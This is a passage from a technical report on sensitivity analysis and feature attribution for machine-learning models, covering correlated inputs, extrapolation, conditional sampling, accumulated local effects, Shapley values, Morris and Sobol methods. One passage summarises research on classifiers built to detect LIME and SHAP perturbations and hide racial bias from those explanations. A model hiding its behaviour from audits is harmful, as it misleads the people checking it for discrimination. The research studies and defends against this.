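Suppose two daily readings have a correlation of 0.99. On 95% of days, the first reading is within about 0.28 standard deviations of the value predicted from the second. If we lower the first reading by 0.5 standard deviations and hold the second fixed, only about 6% of days are within that range.

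With more than two inputs, R² replaces ρ². R² is the share of x_j's variance that a regression on all the other inputs can explain. For a grid cell with eight neighbours, R² can be higher than the squared correlation with any one neighbour. If the other inputs determine x_j exactly, x_j has zero spread once they are fixed, so any step in x_j, however small, moves the input outside the data distribution.

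### Training doesn't settle the answer

A smaller step keeps the altered sample closer to the data, but a second problem remains at any step size. Suppose x_1 and x_2 are equal in every training sample, and the correct output is the value they share. Then the model

f(x) = a·x_1 + (1 − a)·x_2

makes perfect predictions for every value of a. Its sensitivities to the two inputs are a and 1 − a. The table gives its responses to reductions of 0.1.

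| a | Lower x_1 | Lower x_2 | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

These four models give contradictory rankings of the inputs, and one predicts a rise when x_2 falls. More test data of the same kind can't help us choose among them, because all four always predict it correctly. Only the response to changing the inputs together is the same for all four.

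In simple cases, we can work out what determines a. Suppose we train the linear model w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. Because the two inputs are equal, both weights always receive the same adjustment, and the difference between them never changes. If the random starting weights are 0.3 and −0.1, training adds 0.4 to each and ends at 0.7 and 0.3. With the starting weights swapped, it ends at 0.3 and 0.7. The ranking of the inputs therefore depends on the random starting weights. A penalty on large squared weights, which is common in practice, would pull both weights to 0.5, but that also reflects the training method rather than the weather.

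Real inputs are rarely exact duplicates, so the data contain some information about the separate slopes, but not much. In a linear regression with two inputs correlated at 0.99, it takes about 50 times as many samples (1/(1 − 0.99²)) to estimate each slope as precisely as with uncorrelated inputs.

The 360 networks trained on artificial sea-surface temperature maps, described in the previous section, seem to have had this freedom. Summing the scores of the single cells in a square gave almost the same result as scoring the square as one input. If correlation had mainly interfered with the scoring method, the two results should have differed, so most of the disagreement probably arose because the networks had learned different functions.

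### Experiments outside the data

Hooker and Mentch tested what happens when an analyst forces a model to extrapolate. They simulated ten inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an output that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The weights were 1 for the first five inputs, 0 for the sixth, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5 for the last four. They trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 samples, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance.

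When all ten inputs were independent, the linear model, the forest and the neural network all matched the true weights. The researchers then gave x_1 and x_2 a correlation of 0.9 and left the formula unchanged. The forest and the neural network ranked both above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above the input with a weight of 1.2. The linear model kept the correct order. The error therefore required both correlated inputs and a flexible model, because a straight line fitted near the data keeps the same slope everywhere else.

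A simpler simulation shows how this happens. The output was x_1 plus noise, x_2 had no effect, and the two inputs again had a correlation of 0.9. The samples lie along a diagonal band, but shuffling x_2 scatters them over the whole square. A decision tree predicts by averaging the training samples in the same rectangle as the new point. The corner where x_1 is high and x_2 is low has no training samples, so the rectangle covering it extends to samples elsewhere, which may have high values of both inputs or low values of both. The forest's predictions in that corner therefore depend on x_2, although the true output doesn't, and this raises the importance of x_2.

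Neural networks failed differently from the forest, which is biased in the corners. Across 100 networks trained on data of this kind, predictions varied much more outside the band than inside it, so a prediction in the corners depends heavily on which network is used.

These experiments used shuffling, which moves an evenly spread input by a third of its range on average, a much larger change than the reductions in this report. Hooker and Mentch say that local slopes avoid extrapolation but miss a threshold that lies far from every observed sample. They seem right that local slopes stay close to the data, but with the duplicate inputs even a local slope extrapolates. The slope for x_1 at an observed sample describes a move away from the line x_1 = x_2, and the data contain no samples off that line.

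A model can also be deliberately built to behave differently on unrealistic inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) took classifiers that relied only on race or gender and kept two popular explanation methods from revealing this. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for randomly altered copies of an input, and SHAP also replaces some of the input's values. Many of these copies look nothing like real data, so the researchers combined each biased classifier with a detector that could tell them apart from realistic inputs. The combined model discriminated on realistic inputs and used a harmless rule on the rest.

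One test used the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The disguised model built to fool LIME gave the same answers as the openly biased one for every held-out defendant, yet LIME ranked an irrelevant input first every time. The version aimed at SHAP was less polished. It agreed with the biased model in 91% of cases and moved race out of first place in 84%. The trick depends on the detector. When it couldn't tell altered inputs from real ones, both methods correctly named race. (*SHLIME*, from 2025, is a later attempt to foil such attacks.)

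Two models can agree on all the real data and have opposite explanations, so good accuracy on a test set doesn't validate a model's response to an unrealistic input, even if nobody has tampered with the model. The experiment doesn't show how often models go wrong in this way without tampering. According to Higgs and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much off-distribution inputs distort explanations of realistic Earth-system models.

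### Checking the distance

The least an analyst can do is measure how far each altered sample lies from the data. For two standardised inputs z_1 and z_2, the Mahalanobis distance D takes their correlation into account:

D² = (z_1² − 2ρ·z_1·z_2 + z_2²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both stations' readings start at their averages, lowering one by half a standard deviation gives D = 3.5, while lowering both by that amount gives D = 0.5. About 95% of real samples have a D below 2.4, so lowering only one reading produces an unusual sample, but lowering both together does not.

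This formula suits data that form a single oval cloud. For other shapes, an analyst can measure the distance from each altered sample to its nearest training sample and compare it with the same distance for unaltered test samples. The analyst can also use the attack's detector as a check, by training a classifier to tell real samples from altered ones. If the classifier does much better than chance, the perturbation is too unrealistic.

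Scholbeck and colleagues would shorten the step or drop the samples that fail the check. With strongly correlated inputs, dropping samples can leave a small and unrepresentative subset on which to compute the norm. The 6% of days left after the half-standard-deviation cut are those on which the first station was already unusually warm compared with the second. Shortening the step is better, but the check can then be misleading, because a step of 0.1 passes easily at a correlation of 0.99 even though the model's slope in that direction may still depend more on its starting weights than on the data.

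### Moving related inputs together

Another remedy is to change the related inputs too. Higgs and colleagues suggest perturbing "super-features", such as fields that are physically coupled or that form one continuous structure, so that the altered state could occur. The previous section covered moving the pieces of one variable as a group. Moving different variables together also requires deciding how far to move each one.

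A natural rule is to lower x_1 by d and let x_2 fall by the amount that usually accompanies such a drop. For standardised inputs with a linear relationship, that amount is ρ × d. If the model is b_1·x_1 + b_2·x_2, the response is

Δ = −d × (b_1 + ρ·b_2)

For the duplicate inputs, ρ is 1 and the response is −d for every value of a, so the joint move measures something that the training data do determine.

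Letting correlated inputs change together can attribute influence to a variable that the model never uses. Suppose the model is f(x) = x_2, and x_1 and x_2 have a correlation of 0.99. Lowering x_1 by 0.5 then lowers both x_2 and the prediction by 0.495. By this measure x_1 is almost as influential as x_2, although replacing x_1 with random digits would leave every prediction unchanged.

Letting the other inputs change too can cause the opposite error, making a variable with a large effect look irrelevant. Suppose f(x) = x_1 + x_2 and the inputs have a correlation of −0.99. Lowering x_1 alone by 0.5 lowers the prediction by 0.5. If x_2 changes with it, x_2 rises by 0.495 and the prediction barely changes. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, use a similar pair of inputs to argue against importance scores that must add up to the variance of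 the predictions. Both inputs would score close to zero, which would mislead anyone who could later control them separately.

The analyst also has to decide which other inputs to change along with x_1. If x_1 is humidity, for example, the analyst must decide whether cloud cover or pressure should change with it. A study that reports a joint response without naming these inputs and the step applied to each has described its experiment incompletely. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* advises comparing several groupings, which seems wise here too.

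### Conditional sampling

An analyst can also keep x_2 fixed and replace x_1 with a value drawn at random from the distribution of x_1 among samples with the same x_2. In the station example, if the second station reads 25 °C, the new value for the first comes from a distribution centred on 24.95 °C with a spread of 0.7 °C. The altered sample stays realistic, and an input that the model never uses still scores zero because no other input changes.

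Conditional sampling gives correlated inputs very low scores, though. For the model f(x) = x_1, ordinary shuffling changes the prediction by an RMS of 1.41 standard deviations, but conditional sampling changes it by only 0.20 when x_1 has a correlation of 0.99 with another input. The squared change is about a fiftieth as large, although the model and its slope are the same.

Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. They also found it in three related methods, which retrain the model after removing x_j, shuffling it or resampling it conditionally. All four methods broadly agreed on the order of the inputs, and all ranked x_1 and x_2 lower when those two were correlated. For a linear model, the scores are all roughly proportional to the squared weight of x_j times its variance given the other inputs. Dividing by that variance would undo the effect, but the correction is exact only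 for linear models.

They also compared two of the methods on real data, using a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature looked important when they shuffled its values and kept the original model, but quite unimportant when they shuffled its values and trained a new model, presumably because the new model could get most of the same information from other inputs. Both results can be correct, because the first measures how much the original model relied on temperature and the second measures how well a new model could predict without it.

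Hooker and Mentch prefer conditional and retraining methods to ordinary shuffling, but Zhu and Apley consider underestimating a variable just as harmful as extrapolating. Zhu and Apley's view is probably the better one for screening inputs, because two near-duplicates can both score close to zero, and removing both would discard the information they share.

Conditional sampling also needs a model of how the inputs depend on one another. The researchers knew this dependence exactly in the simulations, but it is seldom known in practice. Estimating it for 460 ocean cells would be a research project of its own, and an error in the estimate would again produce samples unlike the real data.

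### Accumulated local effects

The method of accumulated local effects avoids long moves by adding up short ones. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016) proposed it as a way of drawing the effect of one input:

1. Divide the range of x_1 into narrow intervals.
2. For each sample, run the model with x_1 at the lower end and then the upper end of the interval that contains it. Leave the other inputs as observed, and subtract the first prediction from the second.
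3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.

This gives a curve of the model's response across the whole range of x_1. A sample with a value of 0.43 might move only between 0.4 and 0.5, so every sample stays close to its original value. Each input requires two model runs per sample, however many intervals there are. A partial dependence plot requires one run per sample for every value of x_1 plotted.

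Zhu and Apley use the curves to rank the inputs. The simplest score is the variance of an input's curve, but the averaging in step 3 can hide effects that differ between samples. They therefore also sum the individual differences along many paths through the data and take the variance over all the resulting curves. For a linear model with standardised inputs, the score is the squared weight however correlated the inputs are, so there is neither extrapolation nor compensation. In their tests, the rankings closely matched those from shuffling when the model extrapolated well. When it extrapolated badly, the new scores were closer to the known truth than those from shuffling, and with small training sets they also varied less between repetitions.

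The intervals need to be narrow compared with the spread of x_1 given the other inputs. At a correlation of 0.99, they need to be narrower than 0.14 standard deviations, so covering the range from −3 to 3 takes more than 40 intervals. With 400 days of data, each interval would contain about ten days on average, and those at the extremes would contain hardly any.

Accumulated effects also reflect arbitrary features of the trained model. For the duplicate inputs, the two curves have slopes of a and 1 − a. Zhu and Apley accept this because they want a score to describe the model at hand, and they regard a badly trained model as a separate problem. A small fixed reduction has the same strengths and weakness because it is also a local effect. Accumulation adds a view of the effect over the input's full range.

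### Generated edits

For images, a generative model can make the change and adjust the rest of the image to fit. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler give an image editor a written instruction, such as to darken a dog's fur, and gradually increase how strongly the editor follows it. They run the classifier on each version and average the absolute slope of its output along the sequence. To rule out noise, they compare this score with scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the same outputs.

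The method was tested on three networks that separate cats from dogs. One was trained on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When the fur in all the test images of dark cats was lightened, the average scores were 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the two biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. The gap was smaller in another comparison, where the biased networks scored 0.0109 and 0.0110 and the unbiased one scored 0.0099. The clearest difference there was that only the biased networks' answers changed.

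The editor is the weak point because it has learned correlations of its own. If an edit meant to darken the fur also darkens the background, the classifier may be responding to the background. Penzel and Denzler note that users can check the edited images by eye. That works for dogs, but few people could look at a generated week of humidity, wind and pressure and see that the editor had shifted a front by 50 kilometres. A weather version would need numerical checks on every field that was supposed to stay the same. Allowing any other field to change would bring back the problem of changing several inputs together.

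### True to the model or true to the data?

The table compares the methods on three models. The data have two standardised inputs, x_1 and x_2, with a correlation of 0.99. One model uses only x_1, one uses the average of the two inputs and one uses only x_2. On real samples, their predictions typically differ by 0.14 or less. Each entry in the table is the absolute value of the score for x_1.

| Method | f = x_1 | f = (x_1 + x_2)/2 | f = x_2 |
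|---|---|---|---|
| Lower x_1 alone by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lower x_1 by 0.5 and let x_2 follow | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resample x_1 given x_2 (RMS change) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects (standard deviation of the curve) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

Only the joint move cannot distinguish the three models. Whether that is a defect depends on what the analyst wants to know, and researchers have debated this for years, mostly in work about Shapley values.

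SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of x_j is the average change in the expected prediction when x_j is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing a sample's inputs one by one. To calculate an expected prediction, the analyst has to fill in the hidden inputs. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known ones, which can create impossible combinations. The conditional version draws values that are typical given the known ones, so it can give a nonzero Shapley value to an input that the model never uses.

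*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a disagreement over which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model where no data exist and can give implausibly large scores to correlated inputs. A compromise keeps the interventional calculation but fills in only realistic combinations. The conditional version is also harder to calculate, and *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies the need to model the dependence between inputs as that version's main disadvantage.

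Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither side is right in general. They trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body-mass index wasn't among the inputs. The interventional version gave it no credit, but the conditional version gave it some because it is correlated with inputs the model uses. That credit misdescribes the model's arithmetic, but it could still help an auditor find out whether a model depends indirectly on something its designers deliberately left out, such as race.

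Their case for staying true to the model concerns loans. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by both versions, and set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model of this type an input's interventional value is exactly the change in the log odds of default when that input alone moves to its average. The ranking was therefore based on nearly the same quantity that the test measured. It is still the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision.

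To illustrate staying true to the data, Chen and colleagues used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave credit to genes the Lasso had ignored. But they also found that an Elastic Net, which tends to share weight among correlated inputs, spreads this credit during training, so an analyst can use the simpler interventional scores. For scientific questions this seems the better route, since the model and its explanation then describe the same thing.

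A response norm from a fixed model describes the model's behavior rather than the relationships in the data. An office that wants to know what a faulty humidity sensor would do to its forecasts should lower humidity alone, because a real fault would leave the other inputs unchanged and the model would receive exactly that unrealistic combination. If the office wants to know which variables carry information about rain, it should report the joint response next to the separate one, because a variable the model ignores may carry nearly the same information as one it uses. When x_1 scores 0 alone and 0.50 jointly with x_2, readers can see that the model gets the information from x_2, and that another network might have taken it from x_1.

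## What does changing one input at a time fail to show?

A model's output can depend on an input and still stay the same when only that input changes. Suppose a model returns the larger of two inputs, f(x) = max(x_1, x_2), and both are 1. Lowering only x_1 to 0.9 leaves the output at 1, because x_2 is still 1. Lowering only x_2 also leaves it at 1, but lowering both to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.9.

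The inputs are redundant at this sample, so an analyst who lowered them only one at a time would conclude that the model ignores both. Increases have the opposite problem, because adding up the separate responses overstates the combined effect. Raising either input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, but so does raising both, so the sum counts the same effect twice. Many image networks contain layers that do this same calculation. They pass on only the largest value in each small patch, so neighbouring pixels can be redundant in the same way.

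Two inputs interact if changing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes:

interaction = joint response − (response to x_1 alone + response to x_2 alone)

For the reductions above, this is −0.1 − (0 + 0) = −0.1.

A product behaves differently. If f(x) = x_1 × x_2, the effect of x_1 depends on the value of x_2.

| Sample (x_1, x_2) | Response to lowering x_1 by 0.1 |
|---|---|
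| (2, 5) | −0.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0 |
| (2, −5) | +0.5 |

At (0, 0), changing either input alone has no effect, however large the change. This is a problem because (0, 0) is the obvious reference setting when inputs are standardised to have an average of zero.

An analyst can look for interactions by changing inputs in pairs, but fourteen weather variables form 91 pairs and 364 triples. Small steps also make interactions hard to see in a smooth model. At (2, 5), lowering both inputs by 0.1 gives a joint response of −0.69, while the separate responses add up to −0.70. The interaction is only 0.01, even though the effect of x_1 reverses elsewhere. Variation in a single-input response across samples is a much clearer sign of interaction.

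No set of scores with one score per input can express the behaviour of the max function. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result, that attributions that give each input its own score fail even for some very simple functions of one group of correlated inputs. Scoring whole groups avoids the problem.

### The empty cube

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered a geometric argument that they hoped would settle the case against one-at-a-time designs. Scale every input to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible inputs fill a square, a cube or a cube of higher dimension. Start at the centre and move one input at a time by up to 0.5. Every point reached this way lies inside the ball that just touches the faces of the cube, and none lies near a corner. For k inputs, where k is even, the ball fills this share of the cube:

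π^(k/2) / (2^k × (k/2)!)

| Inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 14 | 0.004% |

Even these shares overstate the coverage, because the design visits only k lines through the centre of the ball. With ten inputs, it leaves at least 99.75% of the cube unexplored. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (Saltelli, UABDivulga, 2016) gives the example of a chemical reaction that becomes explosive only for certain combinations of inputs, which such a design would never find.

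Changing one input at a time can't detect interactions, because it never moves two inputs together. This is a more serious weakness than the volume it leaves unexplored. Any practical design leaves most of a ten-dimensional cube empty, since trying just two values of each input in every combination takes 1,024 runs. Unexplored corners also do no harm if the model only adds up the separate effects of its inputs. For example, moving x_1 and x_2 separately along their whole ranges from one central point is enough to determine x_1² + sin(x_2) everywhere, although the function is far from linear.

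Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, studied how common it is to change one input at a time. They searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis, took the twenty most cited in each of 19 fields, and kept the 280 that were relevant. According to their abstract, 42% failed to explore the input space properly.

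The main table in the same paper gives a different breakdown: 34% one-at-a-time, 41% global (varying the inputs over their whole space) and 25% unclear or with no sensitivity analysis. The 42% matches a table in the 2017 preprint, which leaves out the unclear cases. That exclusion alone would give 45% (34 out of 75), so the preprint's table also seems to count a paper once for every field it belongs to. The most reliable figure is probably that in 57 of the 280 papers, or 20%, the researchers varied one input at a time in a model that was clearly nonlinear.

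Changing one input at a time is attractive because it is simple and because moving many inputs far from a trusted baseline can make a simulation crash. Saltelli and colleagues, however, see such crashes as an advantage because they expose bugs.

### The reply: many starting points

The geometric argument applies to designs with a single centre, whereas a response norm starts from N observed samples. Saltelli and colleagues themselves classify methods as global if they repeat small one-input steps at many places. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis* (2011) describes a radial design, which starts from a random point, steps once in each input, and repeats this from other random points. An ordinary one-at-a-time analysis is a radial design with one starting point. The paper recommends adding more starting points as an improvement that takes little extra computation and still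 changes only one input at each step.

Repeating the measurement across many samples detects the sensitivity missed in both opening examples. If x_1 and x_2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, lowering either by 0.1 changes max(x_1, x_2) by an RMS of 0.066, because most samples are not ties. For the product of two independent standardised inputs, lowering either by 0.1 gives an RMS response of 0.1, even though the response at the centre is zero.

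Using more samples doesn't help when two inputs are redundant throughout the data set. If x_1 and x_2 are equal in every sample, each sample is a tie, and the separate norms for both inputs stay at zero however large N is. The analyst then has to lower both inputs together.

For a trained network, observed samples are better starting points than random ones, because many random combinations of input values are unlike the data the network was trained on. But the results then hold only for the conditions in the observed data.

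As with averaging responses over a map, the result depends on whether the analyst averages before or after measuring variation. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches. For the product of standardised inputs, the partial dependence curve (the average prediction at each value of x_1) is flat, because the rising and falling samples cancel. Palar and colleagues instead draw a separate curve for each sample, measure the standard deviation along each one, and then average those standard deviations. For the product of two standard normal inputs, this gives 0.80 instead of 0.

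### Morris elementary effects

The Morris method of 1991 is the closest established relative of a response norm. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe both the original and an improved version. Each of the k inputs runs from 0 to 1 and takes one of p evenly spaced levels. The elementary effect of input i at a point x is

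EE_i(x) = [f(x_1, …, x_i + D, …, x_k) − f(x)] / D

The usual Morris step is D = p / (2(p − 1)), where p is the number of levels. With four levels, D is 2/3, so each step covers most of an input's range. The reductions in this report are small by comparison.

The calculation follows a path:

1. Pick a random starting point on the grid and run the model.
2. Change one input by D and run the model again. The difference divided by the change gives that input's effect.
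3. Keep the change, move another input, and continue in random order until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from r different starting points, usually 10 to 50.

With k inputs, each path takes k + 1 runs and gives one effect per input, so r paths take r(k + 1) runs. Ten paths with fourteen inputs take 150 runs.

The analyst then calculates three summaries for each input: the mean effect μ, the mean absolute effect μ*, and the standard deviation σ. Campolongo and colleagues introduced μ* because positive and negative effects can cancel in μ, and they recommend reading μ and μ* together. The effect keeps the same sign if both are large, and changes sign if only μ* is large.

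A large σ can mean either curvature or interaction. The effect of x_1 varies between samples for x_1²/2 because it depends on x_1 itself, and for x_1 × x_2 because it depends on x_2. Plotting the effects against x_1 distinguishes the two cases, since the points fall on a line for x_1²/2 and scatter for x_1 × x_2. The same plot works for the responses used to compute a response norm and needs no extra runs.

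Campolongo and colleagues also tested the method on groups of inputs, using a nine-input function whose true sensitivity scores were known. When one group clearly dominated, it had the highest μ*. In the hardest test, each of three groups mixed important and unimportant inputs, and the groups' true scores were close (0.44, 0.43 and 0.39). The method ranked the top group first but reversed the order of the other two. That seems acceptable for screening, where the aim is to discard inputs that don't matter.

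### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide up the variance of the output instead of averaging responses. If the inputs are independent, the variance splits into a part for each input, a part for each pair, and so on:

V(y) = ΣV_i + ΣV_ij + … + V_12…k

The first-order index is the share that belongs to one input alone:

S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] / V(y)

S_i is the share of the prediction's variance that we would expect to disappear if we learned x_i. To calculate it, we fix x_i and average the prediction over all the other inputs, repeat this for other values of x_i, and divide the variance of those averages by the prediction's total variance.

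The total index adds every interaction that involves the input:

T_i = E[V(y | x_~i)] / V(y)

Here x_~i means all the inputs except x_i. This time we fix those other inputs, take the variance of the output as x_i varies, and average that variance over settings of the others. T_i is the share of the output's total variance that we would expect to remain if we knew every input except x_i.

| Model | Distribution of each input | S_1 and S_2 | Interaction | T_1 and T_2 |
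|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 + x_2 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x_1 × x_2 | mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x_1 × x_2 | mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| max(x_1, x_2) | evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The two rows for the product show that interaction depends on the range of the inputs as well as the formula. The product behaves almost like a sum around a mean of 10. The total indices can add up to more than 1 because each interaction counts once for every input involved.

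Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, explain how to estimate the indices from model runs. The analyst draws two independent tables of N random samples, A and B. For each input, a further table copies A but takes that one column from B. Running the model on all of them costs N(k + 2) runs. Puy and colleagues then compared eight formulas for T_i under randomly varied test conditions. One of the most accurate was Jansen's:

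T_i ≈ (mean squared difference between the predictions for A and for the mixed table) / (2 × V(y))

Each row of A differs from the matching row of the mixed table in only one input, so the difference between their outputs is a response to that input alone. The total Sobol index is therefore the squared RMS response divided by twice the output variance, where the input is redrawn at random instead of reduced by a fixed amount. The factor of 2 appears because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Changing one input at a time can therefore account for interactions of every order if the starting points vary enough, but it doesn't show which inputs interact.

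The table compares the costs for fourteen inputs.

| Method | Model runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step from a single centre | k + 1 | 15 |
| Morris, r paths | r(k + 1) | 150 for r = 10 |
| Response norm, N samples | N(k + 1) | 6,000 for N = 400 |
| Sobol, first-order and total | N(k + 2) | 16,000 for N = 1,000 |

When a simulation is slow, analysts often train a fast substitute and analyse that instead. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, did this for a ten-parameter model of metal strength. A substitute built from 1,000 runs gave essentially the same main and total indices as two million runs of the model itself. One parameter alone explained about 70% of the variance, and its interaction with another explained a further 6%. A trained neural network is usually fast enough to analyse directly.

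For weather data, the independence assumption is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. When inputs are correlated, the variance no longer splits cleanly into separate parts, and the mixed tables contain unrealistic combinations of values. Francom and Nachtsheim advise checking first whether the inputs can vary independently, and choosing another method if they can't.

### Global methods on neural networks

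Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, calculated Sobol indices for a network with ten hidden units that predicts diabetes from eight patient measurements. They increased the sample size from 128 to 65,536 points until the estimates settled. Glucose, body-mass index and age had the most influence.

Retrained on only those three inputs and insulin, the network classified about 80% of the 200 test patients correctly, compared with 82.5% when it used all eight inputs. Retrained on the other four, it classified about 69% correctly. This supports the choice of the top four as a group, because using them alone misclassified only about five more patients than using all eight. It doesn't establish their order within the group, and the eight inputs aren't independent. Age and the number of pregnancies, for example, tend to rise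 together.

Miao and Matveev considered Sobol indices practically impossible to compute for large image networks, so they went back to changing one pixel value at a time for a network with 3,072 input numbers. But a later paper, *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025), estimated first-order indices for two analog networks with about 10,000 and 200,000 uncertain parameters. The aim was to find which parameters most needed more precise programming. The method uses existing samples, so it needs no mixed tables. It doesn't yet cover interactions, which, according to the paper, are likely to be important in these networks.

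Another approach is to reduce the number of inputs. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) varies a few parameters that transform the whole image, and calculates Sobol indices for those parameters instead of for pixels. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) does something similar with combinations of image alterations. The same could be done with a rainfall model. One number could shift the whole humidity field, another the pressure field, and so on, leaving fourteen inputs instead of thousands. The shifts would have to be small, because large shifts drawn independently could combine very dry air with heavy cloud.

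### Why permutation importance and Shapley values can disagree

Permutation importance and Shapley values are popular ways to rank inputs, and they can rank the same model's inputs differently even when those inputs are independent.

One reason is that the measures treat interactions differently. Permutation importance shuffles x_j, which replaces it with an independent draw, as the Sobol calculation does. If the model's errors are unrelated to its inputs, shuffling raises the mean squared error by 2 × V(y) × T_j, so each input gets full credit for every interaction it takes part in.

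Shapley values share that credit. In the version for variance that Francom and Nachtsheim describe, the value of a set of inputs u is v(u) = V[E(y | x_u)], the variance explained by knowing them. The Shapley value of input i among p inputs is

Sh_i = (1/p) Σ [v(u ∪ i) − v(u)] / C(p − 1, |u|)

The sum runs over all sets u that leave out i, and C(p − 1, |u|) is the number of such sets with the same size as u. The result is the variance that x_i adds, averaged over every order in which we could learn the inputs.

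For f(x) = x_1 × x_2 + 0.8x_3 with independent standardised inputs, learning x_1 explains no variance if x_2 is still unknown and a variance of 1 if x_2 is already known. The two orders are equally likely, so x_1 and x_2 each get the average, 0.5. Learning x_3 explains 0.8² = 0.64 in any order.

| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
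| RMS response to a reduction of 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

x_3 ranks first by Shapley value but last by permutation importance and the response norm. Shapley values are useful for dividing the total variance into shares that add up to the whole. Permutation importance is more useful for estimating the damage if one input failed.

The methods also differ because permutation importance uses the true outcomes, whereas Shapley values usually describe only the model's output. Suppose the outcome is x_1 + 0.3x_3, but the network has overfitted and predicts x_1 + 0.3x_3 + 0.5x_2, where x_2 is noise. On new data, shuffling x_2 replaces each noise value with another and leaves the average error unchanged, so its permutation importance is zero. Its Shapley value is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for x_3, and a response norm also ranks x_2 above x_3.

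An input can score high without being related to the outcome, even when the score is computed using the true outcomes. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus drift, and another records only the drift. A good model subtracts the second from the first. The drift has no association with the outcome, but shuffling the second sensor's readings would make the predictions much worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists permutation importance, Shapley values and gradients among the methods that give weight to such inputs.

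### An impossibility theorem

SHAP applies Shapley values to single predictions. People often take a positive SHAP score to mean that raising the input would raise the prediction, and a score of zero to mean that the input doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion follows.

Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

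- **Completeness.** The scores for a sample add up to its prediction minus the average prediction over a chosen baseline, such as the training data.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the sample and multiplies that average by the distance.

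The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x_j that the user is asking about. It further assumes that the type of model can behave in any chosen way inside that neighbourhood and vary freely outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough to do this, but linear models aren't.

Now suppose a user sees only the score for x_j and has to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let p_0 be the lowest chance of a correct answer over all models that behave the first way, and p_1 the lowest chance over all that behave the second way. The theorem states that

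p_0 + p_1 ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

Suppose three models each take a single input, z, and predict 0 at the baseline (z = 0) and 0.5 at the sample (z = 1). Any complete method, meaning one whose scores add up to the change in prediction, must give z a score of 0.5 in all three models.

| Model | Score | Response to lowering z from 1 to 0.9 |
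|---|---|---|
| 0.5z | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| z up to 0.5, then flat | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2z up to 0.5, then 1.5 − z | 0.5 | +0.10 |

The score depends on the model's behaviour between the baseline and the sample, while its response to a small change depends only on its behaviour near the sample. The proof generalises this idea by constructing, for any score and any local behaviour, a model that has both.

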